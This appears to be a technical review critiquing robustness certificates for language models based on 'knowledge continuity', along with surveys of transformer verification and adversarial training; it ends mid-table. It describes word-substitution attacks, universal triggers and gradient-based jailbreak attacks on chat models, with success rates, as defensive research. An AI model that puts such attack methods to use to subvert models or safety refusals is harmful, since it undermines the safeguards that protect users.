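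Both mistakes can be fixed. Let $R$ be the largest distance between the representations of two members of $A$. If $x$ is near $A$, some member is within $\delta$ of it, and every other member is within $R$ of that one. By the triangle inequality, $x$ is less than $\delta + R$ from every member. The difference in loss for each pair is therefore at most $\delta + R$ times its ratio, and averaging gives

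$$\mathbb{E}\big[\,|\ell(x) - \ell(a)|\;;\; x \in N,\ a \in A\,\big] \le (\delta + R)\,\varepsilon,$$

where the left-hand side counts all other pairs as zero. Every input in both $A'$ and $N$ differs in loss from the members of $A$ by more than $\eta$ on average. Such inputs alone therefore contribute at least $\eta\, P[A]\, P[A' \cap N]$ to the left-hand side. Dividing by $\eta\,P[A]$, and then by $P[N]$, gives

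$$P[A' \mid N] \le \frac{(\delta + R)\,\varepsilon}{\eta\, P[A]\, P[N]}.$$

This bound is useful if $A$ is a large and compact part of the data. Suppose that $A$ contains half of all inputs, 80% of inputs are near it, $\delta = 0.5$, $R = 1$, $\eta = 0.5$ and $\varepsilon = 0.02$. Then at most

$$\frac{1.5 \times 0.02}{0.5 \times 0.5 \times 0.8} = 15\%$$

of the nearby inputs deviate. In the three-group example, the formula gives about 23, which is correct but useless as a limit on a probability.

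Sun and colleagues describe the certificates in their abstract as "independent of domain modality, norms, and distribution". The corrected formula does look the same for text and images, but $\varepsilon$, $R$ and $P[N]$ all depend on the layer's metric and on the data, and $P[A]$ depends on the data. These quantities have to be estimated again whenever the metric or data they depend on changes.

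One could also measure the share of deviating inputs directly, without volatility. Suppose someone fixes a reference set $A$, draws 2,000 new labelled reviews, and finds that 500 are near $A$ and five of those deviate by more than $\eta$. With 95% confidence, the true share is then below about 2.1%. Volatility has the advantage that a single number gives a bound for every choice of $A$, $\delta$ and $\eta$ at once, but these bounds may be very loose.

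### Certifying one input

A user usually wants a guarantee for one particular text, so $A$ has a single member. Then $R = 0$, but $P[A]$ is tiny. In a dataset of 25,000 equally likely reviews, let $A$ be one review with ten reviews within $\delta = 0.1$ of it, counting itself. For $\eta = 0.5$, the corrected bound is below 1 only if the average volatility is below

$$\frac{0.5 \times \frac{1}{25{,}000} \times \frac{10}{25{,}000}}{0.1} = 0.00000008.$$

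An average can't certify one rare input, because that input could behave very badly and hardly affect the average.

Pointwise knowledge continuity, which limits the volatility $\sigma$ at the input itself, does better. The same argument for a fixed input $x$ gives

$$P\big[\,|\ell(x) - \ell(x')| > \eta \;\big|\; x' \in N\,\big] \le \frac{\delta\,\sigma}{\eta\,P[N]},$$

without the factor $P[A]$. In the example, this bound is below 1 once the volatility at $x$ is below 0.002. Estimating it accurately requires enough data to include the close neighbours of $x$, however, and anyone with that data could simply check the ten reviews.

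Both bounds cover only inputs that come from the data. In these formulas, $x'$ is another random example, not an altered copy of $x$, although Sun and colleagues describe $\delta$ as the size of a perturbation. If no review in the dataset is a misspelt version of $x$, the bounds don't cover misspellings of $x$.

### From knowledge continuity to Lipschitz continuity

Proposition 4.6 is meant to show that knowledge continuity implies a form of Lipschitz continuity when inputs and outputs have metrics. It makes two assumptions. The steps of the model up to the chosen layer must be Lipschitz, so that together they stretch distances by at most some factor $K$. And for every pair of inputs and every label $y$, the output may change by at most $\kappa$ times as much as the loss for that label:

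$$d_Y(f(x), f(x')) \le \kappa\,|\mathcal{L}(f(x), y) - \mathcal{L}(f(x'), y)|.$$

Here $\mathcal{L}(f(x), y)$ is the loss when the output is $f(x)$ and the correct label is $y$. The conclusion is that the model is Lipschitz on average:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{d_Y(f(x), f(x'))}{d_X(x, x')}\right] \le \varepsilon\kappa K.$$

A perfect classifier is a counterexample to the proposition. Suppose the data consists of two equally likely inputs 0.001 apart, one with label 0 and the other with label 1. The model outputs the correct label for both, the loss is the absolute difference between output and label, and the layer is the input itself. All the assumptions hold with $\kappa = K = 1$. Both losses are 0, so the volatility is zero. But the output changes by 1 over a distance of 0.001, which is a slope of 1,000. The average slope over random pairs is 500, because half the pairs contain the same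 input twice. The proposition would require this average to be at most $\varepsilon$ for every positive $\varepsilon$.

The proof goes wrong when it extends a bound for pairs with the same label to all pairs. For pairs with the same label, it is correct. It shows that

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{d_Y(f(x), f(x'))}{d_X(x, x')}\;;\; y = y'\right] \le \varepsilon\kappa K,$$

where pairs with different labels count as zero. So a knowledge-continuous model that meets the assumptions can't be too steep, on average, between inputs that need the same answer.

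Changing the definition of volatility to compare both losses against the same label, $|\mathcal{L}(f(x), y) - \mathcal{L}(f(x'), y)|$, recovers the original conclusion. Dividing this difference by the distance in the layer gives at least $1/(\kappa K)$ times the slope of the model between $x$ and $x'$. So if the average of this ratio is below $\varepsilon$, the average slope is below $\varepsilon\kappa K$, as Proposition 4.6 requires.

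With this repair, the definition also counts correct changes in output as volatility. The perfect classifier in the example now has an average volatility of 500 instead of 0, because it changes its output between two close inputs that have different labels. Allowing such changes was one of the main reasons to measure the loss instead of the output. A definition that always permits correct changes can't also limit how fast the output changes between inputs with different labels.

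The assumption about $\kappa$ is also restrictive. It holds for two classes if the output is the probability of one class and the loss is minus the logarithm of the correct label's probability, but it can fail with more classes. Suppose the probabilities of three classes change from 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 to 0.5, 0.2 and 0.3. The output changes, but the loss does not if the first class is the correct label, so no $\kappa$ is large enough. The same can happen when a language model predicts the next token, because it chooses among many thousands of classes.

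Sun and colleagues write that the assumptions are generally met in computer vision, where layers are Lipschitz and losses are locally Lipschitz. But Proposition 4.6 requires a loss that can't change too slowly, and a Lipschitz condition only prevents the loss from changing too fast.

### From random pairs to every perturbation

Corollary 4.7 aims to turn this average into a certificate like the one for images. It states that with probability at least $1 - \varepsilon\kappa K/t$, a classifier keeps its label at $x$ under every change to the input smaller than

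$$\frac{2^{1/p}}{2t} \times \text{margin},$$

where $t$ is any positive number and $p$ specifies the norm. For Euclidean distance, $p = 2$, and this is the usual radius of $m/(\sqrt2 L)$ with $t$ in place of the Lipschitz constant.

The proof applies Markov's inequality to the average slope to show that the slope between two random inputs is usually below $t$. It then treats the whole function as Lipschitz with constant $t$, although nothing is known about inputs outside the data.

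For example, suppose the data contains only the inputs 0 and 1, both in the first class. The classifier gives scores of $(1, 0)$ everywhere except between 0.01 and 0.02, where it gives $(0, 1)$. Let the loss be the Euclidean distance between the scores and the correct scores. The loss is 0 on both inputs, so the volatility is zero and $t$ can be arbitrarily small. The corollary would then certify the input 0 at any radius with probability 1, but moving that input by 0.015 changes its label.

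The example applies the assumption about $\kappa$ only to the two labels that occur. The corollary as printed lets outputs and labels be any real vectors, and then, if the loss is continuous, only models with constant output satisfy the assumption. If a model has two different outputs, $u$ and $v$, then $u$ has the lower loss for the label $y = u$, and $v$ has the lower loss for $y = v$. As the label moves continuously from $u$ to $v$, the two losses must be equal at some point. There the loss difference is zero but the output difference isn't, which violates the assumption.

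A weaker statement holds if we use the corrected volatility and restrict the assumption to labels that occur. For two random inputs $x$ and $x'$ from the data, the probability that $x'$ lies within the radius of $x$ and gets a different label is at most $\varepsilon\kappa K/t$. This limits how often nearby examples in the data get different labels, but doesn't cover changes chosen by an attacker.

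### From Lipschitz continuity to knowledge continuity

Proposition 4.8 goes in the other direction. If the model is Lipschitz with constant $L$, the loss is Lipschitz with constant $\kappa$ in both the output and the label, and the layers together stretch distances by at most $K$, then the average volatility is at most $\kappa L/K$.

Suppose $f(x) = 0.1x$ and there are two equally likely inputs, 0 and 1, with labels 0 and 1. With absolute loss and the input itself as the layer, $L = 0.1$ and $\kappa = K = 1$. The losses are 0 and $|0.1 - 1| = 0.9$, so the ratio for this pair is 0.9. The average over random pairs is 0.45, which is above the proposition's bound of 0.1.

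The function changes too slowly here, since its output rose by only 0.1 when it should have risen by 1. A Lipschitz constant limits how fast the output changes but doesn't ensure it keeps up with the correct answer. The proof leaves out the part of the loss difference that comes from the change of label. Sun and colleagues do include it in their proof of Proposition 4.4, which is about what knowledge-continuous models can represent.

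Another mistake is that limiting how far the layers stretch distances doesn't stop them from shrinking distances, which can increase volatility because volatility divides by the distance in the layer. For example, suppose that each input is a pair of numbers $(u, v)$, the layer computes $(u, v/1000)$, and the model outputs $v$ by multiplying the second number by 1,000. The layer never increases a distance, so its smallest Lipschitz constant is 1. On the inputs $(0,0)$ and $(0,1)$, both with label 0, the absolute losses are 0 and 1, but the representations are only 0.001 apart. The ratio of the loss difference to this distance is 1,000, and the average over random pairs is 500, while the proposition gives a bound of 1.

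A correct version needs a positive number $c$ such that the layer keeps any two inputs at least $c$ times as far apart as they were originally. Then

$$\mathbb{E}[\sigma] \le \frac{\kappa}{c}\left(L + \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{d_Y(y, y')}{d_X(x, x')}\right]\right).$$

The last term is the average slope of the labels over the data. It disappears if both losses in the volatility are computed against the same label, which leaves $\kappa L/c$. In the example with $f(x) = 0.1x$, the average label slope is 0.5, so the bound is 0.6, while the true average is 0.45.

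Many networks don't have such a $c$. An activation function that replaces negative numbers with zero can give different inputs the same representation. A classifier may also learn to give inputs of the same class similar representations in its later layers, which makes $c$ very small even if no two representations are identical.

The missing label term also affects Sun and colleagues' broader conclusion that every Lipschitz continuous function is knowledge continuous, but not the other way round. Lipschitz continuity doesn't guarantee knowledge continuity without their assumption that the data is sparse. Suppose that inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and a coin toss decides whether each label is 0 or 1. The function $f(x) = 0.1x$ has a Lipschitz constant of 0.1. But half of all pairs have different labels, and their absolute losses differ by at least 0.8 however close the inputs are.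 So the average volatility is infinite when the layer is the input itself.

### The certification algorithm

Sun and colleagues turn Theorem 4.1 into an algorithm for certifying a trained model. The algorithm uses a loss of 0 for right answers and 1 for wrong ones and takes a labelled sample of $n$ inputs as the set $A$.

1. The program draws many new samples of size $n$ from the original one, with replacement, and estimates the volatility in each. This technique is called bootstrapping.
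2. From these estimates, it computes an upper confidence bound $\varepsilon_U$ on the average volatility.
3. It takes the largest distance between two representations in the sample as $B$.
4. It puts these numbers into the theorem, with $1/n$ in place of $P[A]$, and subtracts the resulting bound from 1. It outputs the result, limited to values between 0 and 1, as the certified share of nearby inputs that don't deviate.

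The algorithm inherits the theorem's mistakes. With $1/n$ in place of $P[A]$, the lemma fails at every distance in the layer as soon as the sample has four inputs. For $n = 1{,}000$, the lemma would need $\delta$ to be at least $1.95B$. If $\delta$ is small compared with $B$, the output is close to

$$1 - \frac{\varepsilon_U\,\delta}{\eta},$$

which is the formula that the three-group example refutes.

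The confidence bound also has problems. The algorithm divides the standard deviation of the bootstrap estimates by the square root of their number. But this standard deviation already measures the uncertainty from having only $n$ inputs. Dividing it makes the calculated uncertainty shrink towards zero as the computer draws more bootstrap samples, even with no new data. The printed formula also appears to have the wrong sign, because for 95% confidence it subtracts a margin from the average instead of adding one.

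Suppose 100 bootstrap estimates average 0.10, with a standard deviation of 0.02. The usual upper bound is about $0.10 + 1.645 \times 0.02 = 0.133$. The printed formula gives about 0.097, and correcting only the sign gives 0.103. Even the usual bound can be too low, because the sample may miss a rare pair that dominates the true average.

Sun and colleagues ran the algorithm on layer 6 of GPT-2, an older OpenAI language model, before and after training that penalised volatility. They report that certified robustness increased. Since the algorithm's output depends mainly on $\varepsilon_U$, the increase largely confirms that the penalty reduced volatility. It may not show anything more, because volatility depends on the layer's scale. Doubling that scale would halve $\varepsilon_U$ and extend the same certified share to twice the distance, even if the model's answers stayed the same.

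Sun and colleagues also claim more for the algorithm than the theorem could support. They write that it estimates the probability of "there existing an adversarial example within some fixed radius", but the theorem is about the share of nearby inputs that deviate. If 10 of 1,000 nearby inputs deviate, an adversarial example certainly exists, even though the share is only 1%.

### Limits that the authors acknowledge

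Sun and colleagues caution that the certification algorithm "may not be directly informative" for text without a map from representations back to inputs. A user can't tell which typos or paraphrases are covered by a certificate for all representations within 5 of a review's representation. To find out, the user would have to run the model on each altered text and measure how far the representation moves, but that run would also produce the model's answer to the text. Sun and colleagues suggest using the algorithm before deployment to check whether a change to a model has made it more robust.

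They also describe the guarantee as probabilistic, with the randomness coming from the data, so it doesn't cover attacks that use texts unlike the data. Their examples of such attacks include universal triggers, short strings that make a model misbehave when added to many inputs. They conclude that more work is needed on deterministic guarantees that remain meaningful for discrete inputs such as text.

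## Does knowledge continuity predict and improve resistance to attacks?

The experiments on knowledge continuity don't depend on the theorems. Volatility could predict which models are easy to attack, and training that reduces it could make models harder to attack, even if no valid proof connects volatility to robustness. Sun and colleagues tested both ideas, mainly on IMDB film reviews.

### Predicting attack success across seven models

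Sun and colleagues fine-tuned seven language models (two sizes each of BERT, RoBERTa and T5, plus GPT-2) to classify reviews as positive or negative. They estimated each model's volatility at every layer and averaged the estimates into one score per model. They then attacked the models with TextFooler, which replaces words with synonyms, and recorded how many correctly classified reviews the models then misclassified.

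A regression on the volatility score alone explained 35% of the variance in attack success. A regression on size and architecture explained 28%, and one on all three explained 48%.

Seven data points are too few to establish a relationship of this strength. An explained variance of 35% corresponds to a correlation of about 0.59. If volatility were unrelated to attack success, seven models would still show a correlation at least this far from zero about 16% of the time. The 95% confidence interval runs from roughly −0.29 to 0.93, so the data are consistent with anything from a weak negative relationship to a very strong positive one. If the true correlation is 0.59, a study would need about 20 models to have a good chance of detecting it.

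The rise from 28% to 48% is also weak evidence. With seven models and three other independent inputs, a column of random numbers added to an ordinary regression would explain on average a third of the remaining variance, or 24 percentage points. Sun and colleagues used ridge regression, which gains less from random inputs because it keeps the coefficients small, but a rise of 20 points is still unremarkable.

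They also shuffled each of the formula's inputs among the models to see how much worse the fit became. Shuffling volatility worsened it most, lowering the explained variance by 2.57, from 0.48 to about −2.1. A negative value means that the formula predicts worse than guessing the average. This shows that the fitted formula relies heavily on volatility. It does not show that the formula would work on an eighth model, which they did not test.

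Model size is another possible explanation. Sun and colleagues found that larger models had much lower volatility. Larger models usually have longer representation vectors, which can increase distances and thus lower volatility without making a model harder to attack.

### Low volatility in the layers that predict best

How volatility varied with depth depended on the architecture, but in almost all the models it was low in the later layers. Yet when Sun and colleagues ran a separate regression for each of nine depth ranges, volatility in the later layers predicted attack success best. They call this surprising and conclude that the magnitude of volatility does not necessarily predict vulnerability.

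The formula for volatility partly explains the result, because it divides differences in loss by distances between representations in a layer. A model has one output for each input, so the difference in loss between two inputs is the same at every layer, and only the distance changes. If two reviews have losses of 0.1 and 1.1, and their representations are 2 apart in an early layer and 20 apart in a late one, the ratio falls from 0.5 to 0.05 with no change in the model's answers.

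A graph of volatility against depth therefore shows how far apart each layer places inputs with different losses. These distances often grow with depth, as they did in the Llama and Phi models that Nikolaou and colleagues measured, so low volatility in a late layer is not evidence that the layer is robust.

Comparing different models at the same depth can still be informative. Late-layer volatilities of 0.01, 0.02 and 0.04 could rank three models perfectly by vulnerability, even if all three had a volatility near 1 in their early layers. But this comparison again has only seven models, and it has nine chances to find a strong correlation. If nine independent measures each had a 5% chance of looking significant, there would be a 37% chance that at least one did. The true figure is lower because neighbouring layers are similar, but the best depth range may still have ranked first partly by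 luck.

Sun and colleagues also claim that volatility can "localize vulnerable hidden representations", and that TextFooler largely exploits the middle and final layers. A correlation between models can't establish this. A better test would be to change the volatility of particular layers and then repeat the attack, and their training experiments come close to that.

### Training with a volatility penalty

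The training method adds volatility to the loss that the model already minimises:

$$\text{new loss} = \text{ordinary loss} + \lambda\,\varepsilon_k.$$

Here $\varepsilon_k$ is the estimated volatility at layer $k$ for the current batch of examples, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. For IMDB, Sun and colleagues used $\lambda = 0.01$.

The program picks a new layer at random for each batch. It draws a number between 0 and 1 from a beta distribution, whose two parameters determine which values are likely, and converts that number into a position in the network. About 75% of the draws fall in the later half of the network with parameters (2, 1) and in the earlier half with (1, 2), while (2, 2) favours the middle.

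The penalty uses only losses and representations that the model already computes, so training doesn't require a search for attacks. Sun and colleagues report that training with it is up to twice as fast as adding TextFooler's successful attacks to the training data, and up to three times as fast as ALUM, which trains a model to withstand small changes to its embeddings.

The model can reduce the penalty in several ways. For the two reviews with losses of 0.1 and 1.1, it can improve its answer to the second, which is the intended effect. It can also move the two representations apart, or stretch the whole layer, which lowers volatility without changing any answer. Little in the training discouraged such stretching, because the penalty on large weights was set to only 0.000000001.

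Luo and colleagues describe a penalty based on Lipschitz continuity. It takes the largest factor by which each weight matrix can stretch a vector and sums the squares of these factors. In a simple feedforward network, the product of the factors bounds the Lipschitz constant and can support a certificate. Low volatility on training batches provides no such bound.

### Large gains on film reviews

The table gives the percentage of reviews each model classified correctly. BERT-Attack is another word-replacement attack, which uses BERT to suggest the new words.

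| Model and attack | Ordinary training | Training on TextFooler attacks | ALUM | Volatility penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, no attack | 93.6 | 93.3 | 93.5 | 94.8 |
| BERT, TextFooler | 47.9 | 69.2 | 56.9 | 75.1 |
| BERT, BERT-Attack | 45.2 | 62.5 | 47.8 | 84.9 |
| GPT-2, no attack | 93.6 | 92.0 | 94.9 | 94.9 |
| GPT-2, TextFooler | 63.9 | 64.5 | 49.4 | 87.8 |
| GPT-2, BERT-Attack | 54.9 | 51.3 | 27.5 | 90.6 |
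| T5, no attack | 93.7 | 96.8 | 95.1 | 94.9 |
| T5, TextFooler | 53.9 | 77.8 | 67.1 | 89.3 |
| T5, BERT-Attack | 39.3 | 60.6 | 51.9 | 91.3 |

The penalty gave the best result under both attacks for all three models, with no loss of ordinary accuracy. Sun and colleagues measured robustness on 5,000 reviews, so an increase from 47.9% to 75.1% is far too large to come from the choice of reviews. However, they report only one figure for each model and method, so we can't tell how much the results vary between training runs.

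The comparison may be unfair to ALUM. Its extra loss term originally had a weight of 10, but Sun and colleagues found that fine-tuning failed at this setting and used 0.001 instead. With GPT-2, ALUM did worse under attack than ordinary training, which suggests that it was not working as intended.

The ordinary models also trained for 20 passes through the data, compared with 50 for the models with the volatility penalty. Longer training alone probably doesn't explain the gains, since ALUM also trained for 50 passes, but the clearest control would be an ordinary model trained for 50.

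### Small gains on ANLI

Sun and colleagues also used ANLI, a collection of questions about whether one text follows from another. People wrote these questions to fool language models, in three rounds of increasing difficulty, so the attack is already in the dataset and no program alters the text. Guessing would score about 33%.

| Model | Round | Ordinary training | ALUM | Volatility penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
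| BERT | 1 | 44.5 | 45.2 | 45.6 |
| BERT | 2 | 45.6 | 46.7 | 46.9 |
| BERT | 3 | 33.8 | 46.3 | 45.3 |
| GPT-2 | 1 | 42.7 | 43.8 | 47.1 |
| GPT-2 | 2 | 44.9 | 45.2 | 48.1 |
| GPT-2 | 3 | 43.4 | 44.6 | 44.7 |
| T5 | 1 | 46.1 | 44.5 | 48.2 |
| T5 | 2 | 44.7 | 44.8 | 45.0 |
| T5 | 3 | 46.0 | 44.4 | 44.3 |

Most of the gains over ordinary training are between 0.3 and 4.4 percentage points, and T5 got worse in round 3. The one large gain was for BERT in round 3, where its baseline was barely better than guessing and about ten points below those of the other two models. ALUM improved BERT even more in that round. Each round has only 1,000 to 1,200 test questions, so a difference of one point is about ten answers.

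The contrast with IMDB suggests that the penalty helps much more against automatic word replacement than against questions people designed to be difficult. But ANLI is also a harder task, and a model that answers fewer than half the questions correctly may lack the ability to do better, however stable it is.

### The choice of layer and the strength of the penalty

Sun and colleagues repeated the IMDB training with the penalty concentrated on different parts of the network. Each cell gives accuracy without an attack, followed by accuracy under TextFooler.

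| Model | Ordinary training | Mostly later layers | Mostly middle layers | Mostly earlier layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 93.6 / 47.9 | 94.8 / 75.1 | 89.2 / 74.1 | 87.0 / 68.2 |
| GPT-2 | 93.6 / 63.9 | 94.6 / 85.0 | 94.9 / 87.8 | 93.1 / 84.9 |
| T5 | 93.7 / 53.9 | 95.0 / 88.9 | 94.9 / 89.3 | 94.6 / 88.1 |

Penalising the earlier layers helped least for every model. This fits Sun and colleagues' expectation that early layers mostly reflect wording. But the differences are small compared with the overall gain, especially for T5, so the results only weakly support the idea that attacks exploit particular layers. One reason may be that the penalty uses the same loss differences at every layer. Penalising one layer also changes the others, because they all train together.

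The choice of penalty setting mattered more for BERT, and two of the three settings reduced its ordinary accuracy by more than four points. The main results use the most robust setting for each model. BERT's least robust setting would have scored slightly below training on TextFooler attacks.

The strength of the penalty, $\lambda$, made surprisingly little difference. With GPT-2, every positive value Sun and colleagues tried gave a large improvement, but increasing it by successive factors of ten changed neither robustness nor ordinary accuracy much. They suggest a value between 0 and 0.0001, far below the 0.01 they used in their main IMDB experiments.

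They suggest that the plateau may occur because some of TextFooler's remaining successes changed the correct answer. When that happens, the test counts a model as failing if it correctly changes its label. Knowledge continuity allows the answer to change when it should, so this test can't show one of its main advantages. Having people label the altered reviews would show how often this problem occurs.

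### Weak attacks and overconfident models

Sun and colleagues allowed each attack to query the model at most 300 times per review. TextFooler normally begins by deleting words one at a time to find which ones matter. For an IMDB review of average length, about 230 words, this can use most of the 300 queries before the attack replaces any words.

The attack also seems weak, since ordinary BERT still classified 47.9% of reviews correctly under it. In the CERT-ED experiments, TextFooler reduced an ordinary RoBERTa model to 8% on the same dataset. The volatility penalty may therefore make successful attacks slower to find without making them much rarer. Running the attacks again with a larger budget would help to test this.

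A model can also resist an attack program because its probabilities are uninformative. *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* (Raina, Tan and colleagues, 2024) demonstrated this with DeBERTa, a transformer related to BERT, on short film reviews. The researchers multiplied the model's scores by a large number before converting them to probabilities. This left every label unchanged but raised the model's average confidence to 99.98%. Its accuracy under TextFooler rose from 17.8% to 54.4%, although the same texts could fool it as before.

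TextFooler chooses replacements based on how much they lower the probability of the current label. If that probability stays close to 100% until the label flips, TextFooler has almost nothing to guide its choices. Raina and colleagues found that most of the apparent robustness disappeared when the attacker rescaled the probabilities to a normal range, and they recommend this check for all robustness tests on text.

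The check is particularly relevant to the volatility penalty. The ordinary loss pushes each training example's loss towards zero, and the penalty discourages differences between losses. The easiest way for a model to satisfy both is to be almost 100% confident in the correct label for every training review. Sun and colleagues don't report their models' confidence, so it's unclear how much of the improvement on IMDB would remain after rescaling.

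### Tests that are still missing

Both attacks in the IMDB experiments are standard programs that are not tailored to how the model was trained, so the most informative next test would be an attack designed against the volatility penalty. The attacker could rescale the model's probabilities, use many more queries, and search for rewrites whose representations lie close to those of reviews with the opposite label.

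Sun and colleagues also tested the penalty on three image classifiers, using handwritten digits. It improved or stabilised accuracy under two attacks that use the model's gradients to decide which way to shift each pixel. These attacks were not designed to defeat the penalty either.

Nobody appears to have tested the method on a large generative model. The largest model in the experiments is GPT-2, reported to have about 1.5 billion parameters, and every language task has a short, fixed list of possible answers.

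There also seems to be no independent replication of the prediction or training results. The only follow-up that cites the work appears to be by its first author. *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization* (Sun, 2025) takes a different approach: it measures how much each connection inside a model contributes to the model's performance, and checks whether the ranking of connections stays similar across parts of a task. Multiplying all the contributions by the same number doesn't change their ranking, so this measure avoids one of volatility's problems with scale.

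Sun applied it to models with up to nine billion parameters. In one experiment, a two-billion-parameter Gemma model used different connections depending on whether the longer number in a sum came first or second. For some pairs of lengths, swapping the order changed its accuracy by more than 20 percentage points. The paper studies how well models generalise and includes no adversarial attacks or new measurements of volatility.

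## Does robustness in embedding space carry over to text?

A common workaround for the missing distance on text is to measure changes inside the model. A program replaces each token with its embedding, draws a ball around that vector, and tries to prove that the label stays the same for every combination of vectors in the balls. Vectors have a Euclidean distance, so methods developed for images apply with few changes. This requirement is worst-case and also covers vectors that no text produces, whereas knowledge continuity takes an average over real texts. But users want to know whether the label stays the same when the text changes, and a proof about vectors may not establish that.

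### Proving that a transformer is stable inside a ball

*Robustness Verification for Transformers* (2020) defines the problem for a classifier with two classes. An attacker may change the vectors at certain positions in the text, each by at most $\varepsilon$, and must leave the others alone. Let $S_\varepsilon$ be the set of all inputs the attacker can produce, $c$ the correct class and $c'$ the other one. The verifier has to find the smallest gap between their scores:

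$$\delta_\varepsilon = \min_{X \in S_\varepsilon} \big(F_c(X) - F_{c'}(X)\big).$$

If $\delta_\varepsilon$ is positive, no change of this size can alter the label. The exact minimum is hard to compute, so the usual approach is to find a lower bound. A positive bound is a certificate that the label cannot change, but a negative bound doesn't show whether it can.

As *Are Transformers More Robust?* (2022) explains, the 2020 method gets its lower bound by enclosing every operation in the network between linear bounds. Attention is difficult because it multiplies two uncertain numbers. Suppose that $a$ lies between 1 and 2, and $b$ between 3 and 4. Then $(a-1)(b-3)$ can't be negative, and multiplying it out gives

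$$ab \ge 3a + b - 3.$$

At $a = 2$ and $b = 4$, this bound is 7 and the true product is 8. If both ranges were twice as wide, the largest error would be 4 instead of 1. Doubling the size of the ball can therefore quadruple the error from a single multiplication, and later layers add to it.

DeepT, a 2021 verifier, obtained tighter bounds, partly by using the fact that attention weights sum to 1. *Are Transformers More Robust?* instead looks for the exact size of the smallest change that flips the label.

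These methods work only on small models. According to a survey by Casadio, Dinkar and colleagues (2024) in *NLP Verification*, the transformers in the 2020 and 2021 work had on the order of a million parameters. One of the best current verifiers, α,β-CROWN, can handle networks with tens of millions. The base version of BERT has 110 million, and current language models have billions. *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement* (2026), which tries to tighten the bounds, still considers only encoders, the type of transformer used in BERT, and not models that generate text.

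Verifiers often search for the largest $\varepsilon$ they can prove, but these values depend on the scale of each model's embeddings.

### Which texts a ball contains

A certificate for a ball is valid for every text whose vectors all lie inside it, so one certificate can cover a huge number of word substitutions. If each word in a 20-word sentence has five permitted synonyms, a program has to measure only 100 distances. If none exceeds $\varepsilon$, and the attacker may change every position, a single proof covers all 3.7 quadrillion versions of the sentence.

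However, a word's synonyms may not be close enough to it. Suppose the vector for "good" is 0.3 away from "bad", 0.4 from "fine" and 0.9 from "enjoyable".

- With $\varepsilon = 0.2$, the ball around "good" contains infinitely many vectors but no other word. The certificate covers only the original word, as under the discrete metric.
- With $\varepsilon = 0.4$, the ball contains "fine" but also "bad". A correct sentiment classifier can't pass.
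- With $\varepsilon = 0.9$, the ball also contains "enjoyable", but "bad" is still inside.

Many faithful paraphrases have a different number of tokens from the original text. They lie outside the balls at any radius, because moving the existing vectors can't add or remove a token.

The balls also contain vectors that match no text, and a single such vector can make the proof fail, as La Malfa and Kwiatkowska objected.

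### Regions shaped by paraphrases

Casadio and colleagues call the mismatch between vectors and sentences the "embedding gap", and they measured it on two tasks: recognising when a user asks whether they are talking to a robot, and recognising medical questions. A sentence encoder turned each sentence into one vector, so sentences of different lengths could be compared. A small network with 128 hidden units then classified the vectors, which had 30 coordinates each. The proofs cover this network but not the encoder.

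They compared small and large cubes around each sentence's vector with boxes based on rewrites. To build a box, they generated variants of a sentence by adding typos, changing words or paraphrasing, computed the variants' vectors, and drew the smallest box containing them all. Before drawing the boxes, they rotated the axes to fit the data more closely. Jia and colleagues had already drawn boxes around the substitutes for individual words, and this method extends the idea to whole sentences.

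The table shows the share of regions that the verifier ERAN could prove stable for an ordinarily trained network, and the share of a large collection of rewrites that fell inside the regions.

| Region | Robot questions: proved | Robot questions: rewrites inside | Medical questions: proved | Medical questions: rewrites inside |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cube, 0.005 in each direction | 88.7% | 2.0% | 97.9% | 0.1% |
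| Cube, 0.05 in each direction | 0.0% | 38.5% | 5.0% | 28.5% |
| Box around rewrites | 1.8% | 47.7% | 50.1% | 28.7% |

The small cubes were easy to verify but contained only ten of the 11,209 rewritten medical questions. In 30 dimensions, making a cube ten times narrower divides its volume by $10^{30}$, so a modest reduction in radius can exclude almost every sentence.

Whether ERAN could verify a region depended on its shape as well as its size. The boxes for medical questions had on average about 200 times the volume of the larger cubes, yet ERAN could verify ten times as many boxes as cubes. The boxes extend mainly in the directions in which rewrites move the vector.

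Casadio and colleagues improved the results further by searching each box for the vectors that the network handled worst and training it on those. With a more exact verifier, Marabou, they could then verify 45.1% of the boxes for robot questions and 82.2% of those for medical questions. Correct answers at a few points in a box don't ensure correct answers between them, and adding the paraphrases to the training data instead lowered the verified share for medical questions from 61.6% to 38.2%.

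The figures for rewrites inside the regions include regions that the verifier could not prove. In a later experiment that counted only proven boxes, the best versions contained 21.7% of the rewritten robot questions and 70.6% of the medical ones. But the medical rewrites appear to be the same ones that defined the boxes, since both sets have up to 16 rewrites for each of the same 989 questions. If so, the 70.6% doesn't measure how many new wordings the boxes would contain.

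A box may also contain sentences that belong to the other class. Casadio and colleagues found such sentences in at most three of the 3,400 boxes for robot questions, and in none for medical questions. One was "You a chump", a rewrite of "Are you a chump?". These low counts are encouraging, but the search covered only rewrites of sentences in the dataset.

The paraphrases can also introduce errors. Two people checked a sample of them, all written by a language model. They judged that 78% and 70% of the robot questions still belonged to the original class, as did 88% and 74% of the medical ones. They were unsure about most of the other medical questions. If a paraphrase no longer belongs to the original class, a successful proof for the box built around it guarantees that the network gives the wrong answer there.

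Casadio and colleagues propose placing a small verified classifier in front of a large language model to send risky questions to a system with fixed rules. This avoids verifying the large model, but it still depends on an unverified encoder to place each new question inside a box on which the classifier has been verified.

### Training against changes to embeddings

A ball that contains almost no texts can still be useful for training. In *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, Xhonneux, Sordoni and colleagues (2024) trained five chat models with two to seven billion parameters to keep refusing harmful requests. For each request in the training data, a program took ten steps to find changes to the token vectors that made a harmful answer more likely. The model then learned to refuse despite those changes. The largest permitted change was between 5% and 30% of the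 average length of a token's vector.

Searching among vectors takes much less computation than searching among texts, because the program can follow the gradient. Xhonneux and colleagues estimate that their training needed at least 299 times less computation than an earlier method that trained on text attacks.

They then tested the models with attacks that could change only the text. The table shows the percentage of 40 harmful requests for which each type of attack succeeded, before and after training.

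| Model | Optimised text added to the request | Automated search over prompts | Rewriting by another language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B | 70 → 5 | 12.5 → 5 | 27.5 → 15 |
| Phi-3-Mini | 25 → 5 | 12.5 → 2.5 | 40 → 40 |
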